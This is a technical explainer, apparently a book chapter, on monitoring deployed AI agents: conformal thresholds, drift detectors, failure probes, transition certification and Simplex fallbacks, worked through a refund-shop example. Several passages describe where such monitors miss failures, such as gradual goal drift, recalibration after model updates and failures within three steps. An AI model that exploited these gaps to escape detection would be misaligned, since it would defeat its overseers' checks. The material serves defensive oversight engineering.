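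For the refund shop, 999 calibration cases are far too few for this. The smallest possible p-value is 0.001, so with 100,000 requests and a permitted share of 10%, the procedure must flag at least 1,000 requests or none. Only about 200 requests can be expected to have a p-value of 0.001 (around 100 ordinary ones by chance and at most the 100 outside ones), so the procedure would almost always flag nothing. With 9,999 calibration cases it could work, but about 90 of the outside requests would have to score higher than every calibration case.

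### Weighing reviews against losses

The target of 1% is arbitrary so far. A better choice depends on what a review costs and how much the shop loses when it pays an outside request. The table uses invented detection rates and assumes that a review costs €3 and the clerk always decides correctly.

| False-alarm rate | Outside requests flagged | Reviews a month | Monthly cost if each miss loses €20 | €200 | €5,000 |
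|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0 | 0 | €2,000 | €20,000 | €500,000 |
| 0.1% | 60 | 160 | €1,280 | €8,480 | €200,480 |
| 1% | 90 | 1,089 | €3,467 | €5,267 | €53,267 |
| 5% | 97 | 5,092 | €15,336 | €15,876 | €30,276 |
| Clerks review everything | 100 | 100,000 | €300,000 | €300,000 | €300,000 |

Raising the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 1% adds 929 reviews and catches 30 more outside requests, at a cost of €93 per extra request caught. Raising it again to 5% adds 4,003 reviews and catches seven more, at about €1,700 per extra request caught. Among these options, 1% is therefore the cheapest if a wrong payment loses the shop between €93 and about €1,700. In general, the shop should lower the threshold as long as catching one more outside request costs less than wrongly paying it.

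Conformal calibration limits the number of false alarms that clerks have to review, but the number of outside requests caught in this calculation is still an estimate.

### Average rates and rates for each kind of request

Conformal prediction can also produce a set of possible answers. The score then measures how badly an answer fits the input, and the set contains every answer that scores no higher than the threshold. If the data are exchangeable, the probability that the set contains the correct answer, called its coverage, is at least 1 − α.

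That probability is an average over all cases. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients but never for those under 25. An overall false-alarm rate can hide the same problem. If 90% of ordinary requests are in English and 10% are in Chinese, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.2% on the English requests and 8.2% on the Chinese ones has an overall rate of 1%.

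The shop might prefer a guarantee for each individual case. Barber and colleagues credit Vovk and, separately, Lei and Wasserman with proving that no useful method can provide one without assumptions about the data. If the inputs are continuous measurements and a method guarantees 95% coverage at almost every input, whatever the distribution, then its prediction intervals must have infinite expected length. The reason is similar to the two-world argument. The records practically never contain the exact same input twice, so we can't use them to rule out that the answers behave differently at any one input.

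Barber and colleagues' own theorem concerns a weaker requirement, such as 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. A crude way to meet it is to aim for 99.5% coverage on average. Even if the failures, 0.5% of all cases, all fell within a single tenth of the population, coverage there would be 95%. Barber and colleagues prove that no method valid for every continuous distribution of inputs can do essentially better than this kind of solution in expected interval length.

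A similar limit applies to false alarms. Suppose the shop wants a false-alarm rate of at most 1% in every group that contains a tenth of the ordinary requests. The monitor can then flag at most 0.1% of ordinary requests overall. If it flagged more, the flagged requests could be combined with enough others to make up a tenth, and that group's rate would be above 1%.

The shop can get a guarantee for each group it names in advance. For example, it can calibrate separately on English and Chinese requests, with at least 99 of each for a target of 1%. When groups overlap, Barber and colleagues compute a threshold for each group and apply the highest one among the groups a case belongs to. Their intervals are close to the best of this type if the collection of groups is simple enough for the amount of data. Neither method helps with gift-card requests, because the shop has never seen one and so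 has no cases to calibrate on.

### When the mix of requests changes

If the Chinese share of ordinary requests rises from 10% to 50%, then at the rates above, the overall false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 4.2%, or about 4,200 false alarms a month. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains this failure with a similar two-group example, in which the threshold is too low because the group with low scores is too common among the calibration cases.

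**Weighted conformal prediction.** *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) corrects this by weighting each calibration case by the frequency of such inputs in deployment divided by their frequency in calibration. A Chinese request would count 5 times (50% divided by 10%) and an English one about 0.56 times. The threshold is the score at or below which 99% of the total weight lies. The total includes the new request's weight, which the method assigns to an infinite score to be safe.

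Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wings, using 5,000 random splits of the data. With a 90% target, ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of cases on average without a shift and 82.2% with one. Weighting raised coverage under the shift to 90.8%, but coverage varied more from split to split because it depended mostly on the heavily weighted cases. By a common rule of thumb, the 999 weighted calibration requests in the language example would be about as informative as 360 unweighted ones.

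The guarantee requires exact weights. The experiment used the true weights, which the researchers knew because they had created the shift. The shop can estimate the weights for two languages by counting, but for photos or free text it would need another model, whose errors weaken the guarantee. If the score depends on the correct answer, the change must also be a covariate shift, which the shop can't confirm from the requests alone.

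Large weights can also prevent the monitor from flagging a request. *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) states that the threshold becomes infinite when the calibration cases hold less than 1 − α of the total weight. If a kind of request grew from 0.1% to 2% of the traffic, one new request of that kind would hold about 2% of the weight, so a monitor with a target of 1% could never flag it. A kind that never occurred before has no finite weight. *KMM-CP* (2026), which proposes a practical version of the method, also assumes that deployment contains no inputs that were impossible during calibration. Weighting can therefore correct for a new mix of languages but not for the first gift cards.

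**Online conformal prediction.** Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the threshold after every case. For the refund monitor, let α be the desired false-alarm rate, α*ₜ* the rate the monitor currently aims for, and err*ₜ* equal to 1 after a false alarm and 0 otherwise. The update is

α*ₜ*₊₁ = α*ₜ* + γ(α − err*ₜ*),

where γ is a step size. A false alarm makes the monitor stricter about raising the next one, and each ordinary request without an alarm makes it slightly less strict.

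Over *T* cases, the actual error rate differs from the target α by at most (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (*T*γ), however the data change. If the target and the starting value α₁ are both 1% and the step size γ is 0.005, the bound is 0.2 percentage points after 100,000 requests. After 1,000 requests it is 20 percentage points, which is too loose to be useful to the shop.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of how much stock prices would fluctuate, with a target of 90% coverage. During the 2008 financial crisis, coverage for the mortgage company Fannie Mae was far from the target with a fixed setting but stayed close to it with the adaptive one. They report that the adaptive method did well on all 12 stocks they examined.

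The method needs feedback after every case on whether it made an error. In the stock experiment, the next day's prices provided this. At the refund desk, clerks identify false alarms during review. If the shop wanted to control wrong payments instead, someone would have to check every decision, including those that raised no alarm. The guarantee is also an average over time, so the errors could all fall on Chinese requests or on gift cards.

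### A robot that asks for help

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used conformal prediction to decide when a robot should consult a person. Their system, KnowNo, plans with a language model:

1. The model reads a description of the scene and an instruction and proposes four possible actions. The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model assigns a probability to each option.
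3. The program keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold, which comes from 400 scenarios in which the researchers had marked the correct option.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

Suppose a robot is told to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. If the model gives them probabilities of 50% and 40% and the threshold is 20%, both exceed it, so the robot asks which bowl to use.

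The calibration includes a safety margin because it uses only one set of scenarios. Achieving 85% success with 99% confidence from 400 scenarios requires a calibration target of about 89%.

In a task with several steps, the robot's actions affect what it sees next, so the steps aren't exchangeable. Ren and colleagues therefore treat a whole task as one case and score it by the lowest probability the model gave to any of its correct steps. A threshold calibrated on these scores covers all the steps together.

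Two of the experiments used physical robots:

| Task | Target | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Requests for help | Completed without any help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food by a person's preferences, in several steps | 75% | 76% | 74% | In 58% of steps and 92% of trials | 38% |
| Handling objects in an office kitchen, in one step | 85% | 87% | 76% | In 67% of trials | 51% |

The plans met the target in both experiments, but the kitchen robot completed only 76% of its tasks. The guarantee covers the choice of action and assumes that the robot can carry it out. Ren and colleagues also assume that the scene description is accurate and that the person answers correctly. A real robot would need that answer in time, too. An engineer can test each of these assumptions separately.

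The guarantee still held with a weaker language model, although a weaker model makes the robot ask for help more often. GPT-3.5 tended to favour the last two options regardless of their content, but in a test without the robot, 87% of plans were still correct, with requests for help in 86% of cases.

This holds for scenarios from the same distribution as the calibration set, as they were in this study. In an unfamiliar kitchen, the model might give 99% to a wrong action. That action would then be the only option left, so the robot would act without asking.

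### Escalation in language-model agents

KnowNo turns planning into a multiple-choice question. That approach is harder to apply to free text, where a correct answer can take many forms, so several methods calibrate the decision whether to answer at all. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026), a paper on models that translate questions into database queries, describes earlier work of this kind. Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues scored each answer by its agreement with the model's other answers to the same question, and chose a threshold that bounds the rate of invented answers. Mohri and Hashimoto instead removed doubtful claims from an answer until the rest was factual with a guaranteed probability.

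These guarantees can limit two error rates. Suppose an agent answers 10% of the questions and gets half of those wrong. It answers only 5% of all questions wrongly, but an answer that a user receives has a 50% chance of being wrong. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) argues for controlling the second rate, since everyone can see whether the agent answered.

Keeping an agent's error rate below a set limit can require many abstentions. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* cites a lower bound by Kotte. If a model is wrong on a share μ of all questions, and at most a share α of the answers it gives may be wrong, it must abstain on at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of the questions. With μ = 20% and α = 5%, that is about 16%. This minimum is enough only if every abstention removes a wrong answer.

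Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, measured how much human review current agents need. They gave 16 agent systems 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent investigated the record and gave a verdict with a stated confidence. Verdicts below a confidence threshold went to a reviewer, who Chatrath and colleagues assumed would be right 90% of the time. If *c* is the share of verdicts accepted without review and *a* the success rate among them, the reliability of the whole system is

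*R* = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × 0.9.

Like conformal methods, the method of Chatrath and colleagues sets a threshold on one group of cases for use on others, and assumes that future cases resemble those used to set it. They chose each threshold on 375 cases and tested it on the other 375. A system qualified if the 95% lower confidence bound on its reliability was at least 76%. To allow for luck in the choice of threshold, they aimed five percentage points higher on the first half. Across a range of targets, 95% of the thresholds qualified with this margin and only 46% without it.

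| System | Correct without review (first half) | AUROC of confidence (first half) | Sent to review | Reliability | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.68 | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.60 | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 0.65 | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 0.56 | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more reviews because its confidence was worse at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. GLM-5.2 narrowly met the target on the test cases but didn't qualify because its lower bound was too low. Gemini-3.1-Pro's confidence took only five different values, and only a threshold that sent every verdict to review met the target on the first half.

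The reliability figures combine reviewed and unreviewed work. For Sonnet 5, the formula implies that about 16% of the verdicts accepted without review were wrong. Kotte's bound implies that reducing this to 5% would require reviewing at least 24% of all cases, even if the model's confidence perfectly separated right verdicts from wrong ones. Its AUROC is 0.68, so many more cases would need review.

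The figures also assume that reviewers succeed 90% of the time, a rate Chatrath and colleagues didn't measure. They therefore report the lowest reviewer success rate at which each system would still qualify, which is 68% for Sonnet 5 and about 81% for GPT-5.4. A hospital could compare these numbers with its own reviewers' success rate, provided it measures that rate on the cases the agent sends them, which may be harder than average.

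## Detecting during operation that the agent's model has failed

A threshold for single requests can miss a failure that consists of several ordinary-looking steps. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) describes an agent that had to find young cats in Seattle on a website whose location field already contained "Columbus, OH". The agent typed "Seattle, WA", but the website added this to the old text instead of replacing it. The agent submitted the combined text without checking it, then repeatedly tried and failed to fix the field until the environment ended the run at step 16. Each typing action was well formed, and a predictor that used the agent's token-level confidence never raised an alarm. The failure was visible in the results of the actions, because typing "Seattle, WA" would have left only that text in the field if the agent's model of the website had been right.

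### The prediction error at each step

To use this evidence, a monitor needs a prediction of what the agent will observe after each action. If x̂*ₜ* is the predicted observation at step *t* and *xₜ* the actual one, the prediction error *eₜ* is the distance between them. Ordinary errors aren't zero, so the monitor expresses each one in standard deviations:

*zₜ* = (*eₜ* − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the errors in ordinary operation.

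Suppose the refund agent's model predicts that the payment service will confirm each payment after 2 seconds. In ordinary operation, the prediction is off by 0.4 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2. A confirmation after 2.7 seconds has an error of 0.7 seconds, so *z* is 1.5. If the errors follow a bell curve, about one ordinary payment in 15 has an error at least this large. The chance that five ordinary payments in a row have an average error this large is only about one in 2,500.

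A robot can use the same error to correct its predictions. *Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy* (An, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared a robot's predictions with what it observed after each action, and added a multiple of the accumulated gap to the next prediction. Under changed conditions, such as a different starting position or different lighting, this correction reduced the prediction error by up to 76.4%. Combined with a change in how predictions guide the robot's actions, it raised the average success rate on seven simulated tasks from 40% to 52%.

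The method's convergence guarantee assumes that the error of the uncorrected model is bounded and settles at a constant value. A slightly miscalibrated arm might meet this condition, but a dropped object would not. The method raises no alarm. An engineer who adds one should monitor the uncorrected error, because if the correction works well, the corrected error stays small even where the learned model is wrong.

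### A cumulative-sum alarm

E. S. Page described a simple way to detect small, persistent errors in 1954. The monitor keeps a running sum that starts at zero:

*Sₜ* = max(0, *Sₜ*₋₁ + *zₜ* − *k*).

It raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold *h*. The *allowance* *k* is subtracted at every step, so ordinary errors tend to push the sum back to zero. With an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 5, a slowdown of the payment service might look like this:

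| Payment | Error *z* | Error minus allowance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 5.1 |

The alarm comes at the fifth payment. A threshold on single errors with a 1% false-alarm rate would be about 2.3, and none of these errors reaches it.

If the mean error rises by 1.5 standard deviations, the sum grows by about 1 per step and triggers the alarm after about 5 steps. If it rises by only 0.5, the allowance cancels the increase, and the sum can reach 5 only through chance fluctuations. The alarm then takes an average of 38 steps, according to a standard approximation for independent errors that follow a bell curve. If a refund takes 20 steps and the sum restarts with each one, most affected refunds would be finished before any alarm.

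The same approximation gives one false alarm every 940 steps when nothing has changed. At 100,000 refunds a month and 20 steps per refund, that is about 2,100 false alarms a month, or somewhat fewer if the sum restarts with each refund. Lowering the allowance to 0.25 would reduce the delay in detecting the small shift from 38 steps to 17, but false alarms would come every 140 steps.

These figures hold only if errors are independent. The shop can check this on old logs and will probably find it false, because one slow connection can delay several responses in a row. The shop could instead calibrate the threshold on the highest sum in each of many ordinary refunds, much as the robot planner KnowNo treated a whole task as one case. This accounts for dependence within a refund, but not for changes from month to month.

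### Tests that stay valid however long one watches

A cumulative-sum detector will eventually raise a false alarm if it runs long enough. An *anytime-valid* test limits the probability of ever raising one, even if someone checks the result after every step and decides whether to continue.

Such a test is like a bet against the claim that the agent's model still fits. Suppose that in ordinary operation at most 2% of payments bring a response the model didn't predict. An imaginary gambler starts with €1 and stakes everything on each payment. An unpredicted response multiplies the money by 5, and a predicted one multiplies it by 0.918. At a rate of 2%, the average factor is 0.02 × 5 + 0.98 × 0.918 ≈ 1, so the game is fair.

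*Ville's inequality* states that a gambler who starts with €1 in a fair or unfavourable game, and cannot go into debt, has at most a 1% chance of ever holding €100. If gamblers stopped on reaching €100 and more than 1% of them got there, they would hold more than €1 on average, which such a game doesn't allow. A monitor that raises an alarm when the gambler reaches €100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false one.

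If 10% of responses are unpredicted from the start, the money typically grows by about 9% per payment and reaches €100 after about 55 payments. But the test is slow when the change comes late. After 1,000 ordinary payments the gambler has almost nothing left, so the alarm would take more than 650 further payments. To detect late changes sooner, the monitor can divide the euro into 2,000 parts and put one more part into play at each payment. The game is still fair, and the part that enters when the service changes must grow by a factor of 200,000 to reach €100, which takes about 145 payments.

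The 1% limit holds even if the payments aren't independent, as long as the chance of an unpredicted response, given everything that has happened so far, stays at or below 2%. If the true ordinary rate is 3%, the average factor is 1.04 and the limit no longer holds, so the shop should estimate the rate cautiously from its logs.

*Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) applied an anytime-valid test to agents that combine probabilities from several language-model components. In one example, four components each estimated the probability that a particular sector would produce the largest stock-market launch by a US AI startup in 2026. The sectors covered every possibility without overlapping, so the probabilities should have added up to 1, but they added up to 2.50. Each component was given only its own sector, so none could detect the inconsistency.

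Across 1,876 groups of related questions, 33% to 94% of the combined answers were inconsistent. The test monitors this inconsistency over time. Engineers have to specify how the questions are logically related, and the test can't detect probabilities that are consistent but wrong. To detect that the agent's model has failed, a monitor would have to bet on the outcomes of the agent's actions, as in the payment example.

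### Monitors for language-model agents

Language-model agents usually don't predict the result of each tool call, so the monitor needs its own predictor. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, used a small recurrent network. Its internal connections are random and fixed, and only its last layer is trained, on successful runs. The network predicts the next step's text features, token uncertainty and action data, such as which tool the agent calls and how long the call takes. The monitor keeps a cumulative sum of the prediction errors for each of these three groups and compares the highest sum with a threshold, set so that 5% of ordinary validation episodes exceed it at some point.

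The data comprise 2,823 episodes in 25 datasets. Dubey gives two accounts of how many involved live agents with real tools, 770 in one place and all of them in another. Most of the failures were ones that Dubey had introduced deliberately. The detection rates varied widely across nine datasets:

| Failure | Detected |
|---|---|
| The agent repeats itself | 48–100% |
| Tool errors set off further errors | 17–100% |
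| The agent's goal changes abruptly | 66–86% in four of the five datasets that contain it |
| A tool returns garbled data | 5–50% |
| A search returns the wrong document | 0–20% |

The last two failures change what the agent reads but may not change its behavior, so this monitor has little to detect. Adding features that describe the content of tool results raised detection of content failures from 27% to 58% in a pooled test. But a wrong number in the right format still cannot be detected without an outside source to compare it with.

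The monitor also misses slow changes of goal, because it predicts each step from the recent ones and its predictions stay nearly right when the agent drifts gradually. Some failures happen too quickly for a cumulative sum to detect. In a collection of runs from another research project, 61% of failed runs ended within three steps of the first error, and the monitor detected only 4.8% of failures at the 5% threshold. On Dubey's own data, its advantage over a detector with no memory of earlier steps was 9 percentage points when the run lasted at most three more steps, and 40 points when it lasted nine or more.

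The threshold also depends heavily on the agent. When the monitor was calibrated on one language model and used on another, it had an AUROC of 0.53 and raised an alarm on 75% of successful runs. Recalibrating it on the second model raised the AUROC to 0.89. A vendor's model update could therefore make the refund shop's monitor useless, even if the incoming requests stayed the same.

Simple checks did better than the statistical monitor where engineers could write down what a correct run must contain. Dubey's checks use the tool results an agent received to recompute the total it reports, and confirm that it made every required call. On 120 new episodes, they caught 93% of failures and raised no false alarms in 64 successful runs, though the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 4.6% (at 95% confidence). On an earlier set of episodes, the statistical monitor caught 54% of failures and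 had a false-alarm rate of 17%. The refund shop could check that the agent looked up the order and that the refund doesn't exceed the price paid, but these checks would not catch a gift-card purchase that the agent had no authority to judge.

### Hard tasks and failing runs

A monitor can have a high AUROC without recognising when a run is going wrong. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, give an example with two programming tasks. An agent attempted each task ten times, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that assigned a failure risk of 10% to every attempt at the easier task and 90% to every attempt at the harder one, without looking at any of them, would have an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 attempts. Within each task, its AUROC would be 0.5, because all ten attempts have the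 same score.

In two large collections of repeated attempts by a single model, more than 99.9% of the success-failure pairs used to calculate the usual AUROC compared different tasks. On another collection, a predictor that used only failure rates from other attempts reached an AUROC of 0.945. A monitor can therefore score well by predicting which tasks are difficult. That could help a shop decide which refund requests to send to a clerk from the start, but to interrupt a refund halfway, the monitor needs to detect that this particular attempt is failing.

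Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared successful and failed attempts at the same task by the same model. Early in a run, the monitors they tested reached an AUROC of only about 0.50 to 0.55. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.55 means that a threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate catches 1.6% of failing runs. Dubey's monitor, tested on 67,074 coding runs, did no better than 0.55 in the first 30 steps, even when the evaluation pooled different tasks.

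The signal became stronger later in the runs. For one group of agents, AUROC within a task rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten. Failures were also easier to predict for weaker models. Among 17 models, AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest, although other differences between the models may have contributed.

In simulations with a fixed computing budget, stopping runs early increased the number of solved tasks only if the monitor's AUROC within a task was about 0.84 to 0.93. This requirement doesn't apply to the refund desk, which would have to set its own by weighing its review costs against its losses, as it did for the alarm threshold.

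### What a model's internal states add

An engineer with access to the model's weights can also train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts failure from the numbers the model computes internally. A probe might detect problems that the text doesn't show. Several studies from 2026 compared probes with simple baselines, with mixed results.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found little early signal within a task. Their probes averaged an AUROC of 0.51 on each of two models. When they pooled different tasks, a baseline using only transcript length and number of turns beat the best probe by 0.03 to 0.09. For one model, their data ruled out an AUROC of about 0.55 or more within a task, but not a weaker signal.

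Studies of answers and written reasoning found small gains from using the model's internal states to detect errors. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) added internal states to a detector that already used everything available outside the model's internals, including the question, the answer, the token probabilities and the agreement among repeated answers. This raised AUROC by about 0.004 for recalled security identifiers and 0.039 for multiple-choice questions. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.81 for a probe of hidden states and 0.77 to 0.78 for a classifier that used eleven features of the text, such as the number and length of sentences.

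The strongest evidence for using internal states comes from Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*. They measured how far the model's internal state at each step was from its usual state in successful runs, and scored each run by its most unusual step. This score had an AUROC of 0.79 on 660 simulated customer-service runs, compared with 0.72 for the number of steps, 0.64 for transcript length and 0.55 for a comparison of the text.

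This doesn't contradict the weak early results. Naagarajan and Streif scored complete runs, and their AUROC also compares different tasks, so it may partly reflect task difficulty. In most of the failures, the agent gave up, which costs the shop less than a wrong payment. Among failures without a tool error, AUROC fell to 0.62. The text baseline was also unreliable, reaching 0.81 when one language model played the customers and 0.55 when another did, while the internal measure changed little.

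Even the better monitor would raise mostly false alarms. Naagarajan and Streif found that when its false-alarm rate was 10%, real failures made up 25% of alarms if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% failed. These figures imply that the monitor detects about 63% of failed runs.

### Certifying single transitions

These monitors can react only after predictions have begun to go wrong, but the shop might also want to know in advance which predictions it can trust. Richens and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent that performs almost optimally on a large enough range of long tasks must have learned a model of its environment, and that one can reconstruct this model from the agent's choices. In *World Models in Pieces* (ICML 2026), Lu, Wu and colleagues argue that real agents don't perform this well on everything. They therefore certify one *transition* at a time, meaning the probability that a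 particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state.

They first prove that "general agents are not universal". Suppose an agent achieves a task 95% as often as the best possible agent would. A longer task could require it to succeed 14 times in a row, returning to the start each time. Its chance of success is then less than half the best agent's, because 0.95¹⁴ is about 0.49. With enough repetitions, the ratio of the two chances falls below any fixed level.

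The proof assumes that the agent always acts the same way in the same state and has no memory of earlier attempts, so it doesn't directly cover a language-model agent that reads its own transcript and might learn from the first attempt. It also doesn't identify which parts of the environment the agent has misunderstood.

**Probe goals.** To examine one transition, Lu and colleagues offer the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose the payment service confirms a payment immediately with a probability of 80%, and otherwise only later. The agent can pursue either of these:

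- Start with action *a*, then make 20 payments of which exactly 16 bring an immediate confirmation.
- Start with action *b*, then make 20 payments of which exactly 17 do.

At a confirmation rate of 80%, the probability of exactly 16 confirmations is 21.8% and the probability of exactly 17 is 20.5%, so the agent should start with *a*. If the choice were between 15 and 16, it should start with *b*. An evaluator can infer the confirmation rate implied by the agent's behaviour from the point at which it switches from *b* to *a*, even if nobody can inspect its model.

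In the algorithm, *P* is the true probability, *n* is the number of trials and δ is the permitted failure rate, meaning that the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

1. For each *r* from 0 to *n* − 1, offer the agent a choice between exactly *r* successes after *a* and exactly *r* + 1 successes after *b*. Record its first action.
2. If it chooses *a*, a nearly optimal choice implies that *P* is at most (*r* + 1) / (*n* + 1 − δ(*n* − *r*)). Keep the lowest of these upper limits.
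3. If it chooses *b*, the choice implies that *P* is at least (*r* + 1)(1 − δ) / (*n* + 1 − (*r* + 1)δ). Keep the highest of these lower limits.
4. Certify the transition if the true *P* lies between the two limits and the agent chose *a* at least once.
5. Estimate the agent's implied probability as (*r*\* + 0.5) / (*n* + 1), where *r*\* is the first *r* at which it chose *a*.

With 20 trials and δ = 0.05, an agent that switches at *r* = 16 gives a lower limit of 0.752 and an upper limit of 0.817. The true value of 0.8 lies between them, so the algorithm certifies the transition and estimates the implied probability as 16.5/21, or 0.786. An agent whose model used a rate of 50% would switch at *r* = 10. Its upper limit would be 0.537, which is below 0.8, so the algorithm would not certify the transition.

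**The error bound.** For every certified transition, the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − *P*| ≤ 1 / [2(*n* + 1)(1 − 2δ)] + δ*P*(1 − *P*) / (1 − 2δ),

provided that δ is below 0.5. In the example, the two terms are 0.026 and 0.009, so the error is at most about 0.035. The actual error is 0.014. More trials reduce only the first term. (Lu and colleagues' main theorem calls *n* the goal depth, but in the proof it is the number of trials, and 20 trials produce goals of depth 41.) The bound of Richens and colleagues shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√*n*. In one comparison with *n* = 100, it allowed an error of 5.31 percentage points and the new bound 0.67.

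Lu and colleagues tested the method on simulated grids. In a maze with 625 positions, they placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification. The agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door, but often got stuck in loops when it had to write on the paper. These agents planned their actions using an explicit table of estimated probabilities, so the experiments show that the method can recover such a table from behaviour. They don't test the method on a neural network or a language model.

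### Whether the premises hold for a real agent

The algorithm needs the true probability *P* as an input, so it can check only whether the agent's choices agree with what the engineers already know about the payment service. Lu and colleagues suggest taking *P* from a simulator, logged data or separate measurements. If the shop's logs contain 1,000 payments, of which 800 brought an immediate confirmation, the 95% margin of error on the 80% estimate is about 2.5 percentage points, almost as large as the certified error.

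Lu and colleagues also prove that behaviour alone isn't enough to detect failure. If an agent performs poorly on a set of goals, one can construct a different environment in which the same behaviour would look good. This resembles the earlier two-world argument. Here, the true probability is the outside information that shows which world the agent is in.

The theorem assumes a finite environment that the agent observes completely. A refund agent reads free text and can't see the internal state of the payment service. Engineers could reduce the environment to a few states, such as "payment sent" and "payment confirmed", but the Markov assumption would fail if confirmations depended on something those states leave out, such as how busy the bank is.

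Another assumption is that the agent can get from any state to any other with certainty. This fails in the refund shop, because the agent can't recover money it has paid by mistake. The limitation is serious because a certificate would be most valuable for irreversible actions.

The policy must also be deterministic, but many language-model agents choose their words partly at random. Fixing the random choices would make the agent repeatable, but a small change in wording could still change its answer. An agent that prefers 16 confirmations to 17 in an artificial question might also use a different model when it processes a real refund. Lu and colleagues list agents with random policies, and certification without knowing *P*, as future work.

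Even a valid certificate describes the environment only as it was during the test. If the rate of immediate confirmations later falls from 80% to 50%, a certified agent will have the wrong probability, and no one could tell from the certificate. The shop can check whether the 80% rate still holds by betting against it at every payment. With suitable stakes and a 1% limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm, the shop would typically detect the fall after about 21 payments if monitoring began when the rate changed.

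## Showing that the fallback is safe

If the shop's monitor needs about 21 payments to detect that the payment service has changed, those payments have already gone out by the time the alarm sounds. How much harm follows depends on the fallback. Engineers of aircraft and vehicles often use *run-time assurance*, a design in which a simple controller takes over from a complicated one while there is still time to avoid harm.

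### A simple controller in reserve

The best-known version is the *Simplex architecture*. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a review of the field, describes its parts:

- The **primary controller** does the normal work. It may be a neural network, a complex program or a human pilot, and engineers need not have fully verified it.
- The **monitor** watches for an imminent violation of a safety limit.
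- The **safety controller** is simple enough for engineers to prove what it will do.
- The **switch** gives control to the safety controller when the monitor raises an alarm.

In Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground, the safety controller is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up. The manoeuvre can't complete a mission and doesn't need to. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) applies the same idea to vehicles and robots that use large pretrained models. The design's main attraction is that not every safety claim depends on the model being correct, because the model may act only while the monitor allows it.

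A *shield*, such as the counter that permits one refund per order, blocks or corrects individual actions and otherwise leaves the agent in control. A car's shield might limit speed so that the car can always stop within its sensors' range.

### What the engineers must prove

Call a state *recoverable* if the safety controller can keep the system safe from there on. The engineers then have to prove three things:

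1. **The alarm comes early enough.** The system must still be in a recoverable state when the safety controller takes over, whatever the learned controller does in the meantime.
2. **The switch works.** The safety controller's commands must reach the brakes even if the learned controller has crashed or keeps sending commands of its own.
3. **A safe state is within reach.** The safety controller must be able to get there from every state in which a switch may occur.

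A car that has to stop for an obstacle shows how these fit together. At speed *v*, with a delay *t* for detection and switching and a braking rate *a*, it needs a distance of

*d* = *vt* + *v*² / (2*a*).

At 15 m/s (54 km/h), with a delay of 0.7 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the car travels 10.5 m before the brakes act and 18.75 m while braking. Small changes to the assumptions matter a great deal:

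| Situation | Before braking | While braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 10.5 m | 18.8 m | 29 m |
| Two more seconds of delay | 40.5 m | 18.8 m | 59 m |
| Wet road, braking at only 3 m/s² | 10.5 m | 37.5 m | 48 m |
| The learned controller accelerates at 3 m/s² until the switch | 11.2 m | 24.4 m | 36 m |

The last row is easy to overlook. Nobody has verified the learned controller, so the proof has to cover the worst command it could send during the delay.

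The delay also limits which monitors are suitable. With ten readings a second, a cumulative-sum alarm that needs five readings takes half a second, which leaves 0.2 seconds for switching. But the same alarm needed an average of 38 readings, or 3.8 seconds, to detect a small change, and the car would then need 79 m. A proof also requires the maximum delay, not the average. Simplex monitors therefore usually compare the system's physical state with fixed limits, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. They only have to detect that the system is about to leave the recoverable states, not that the learned model has failed.

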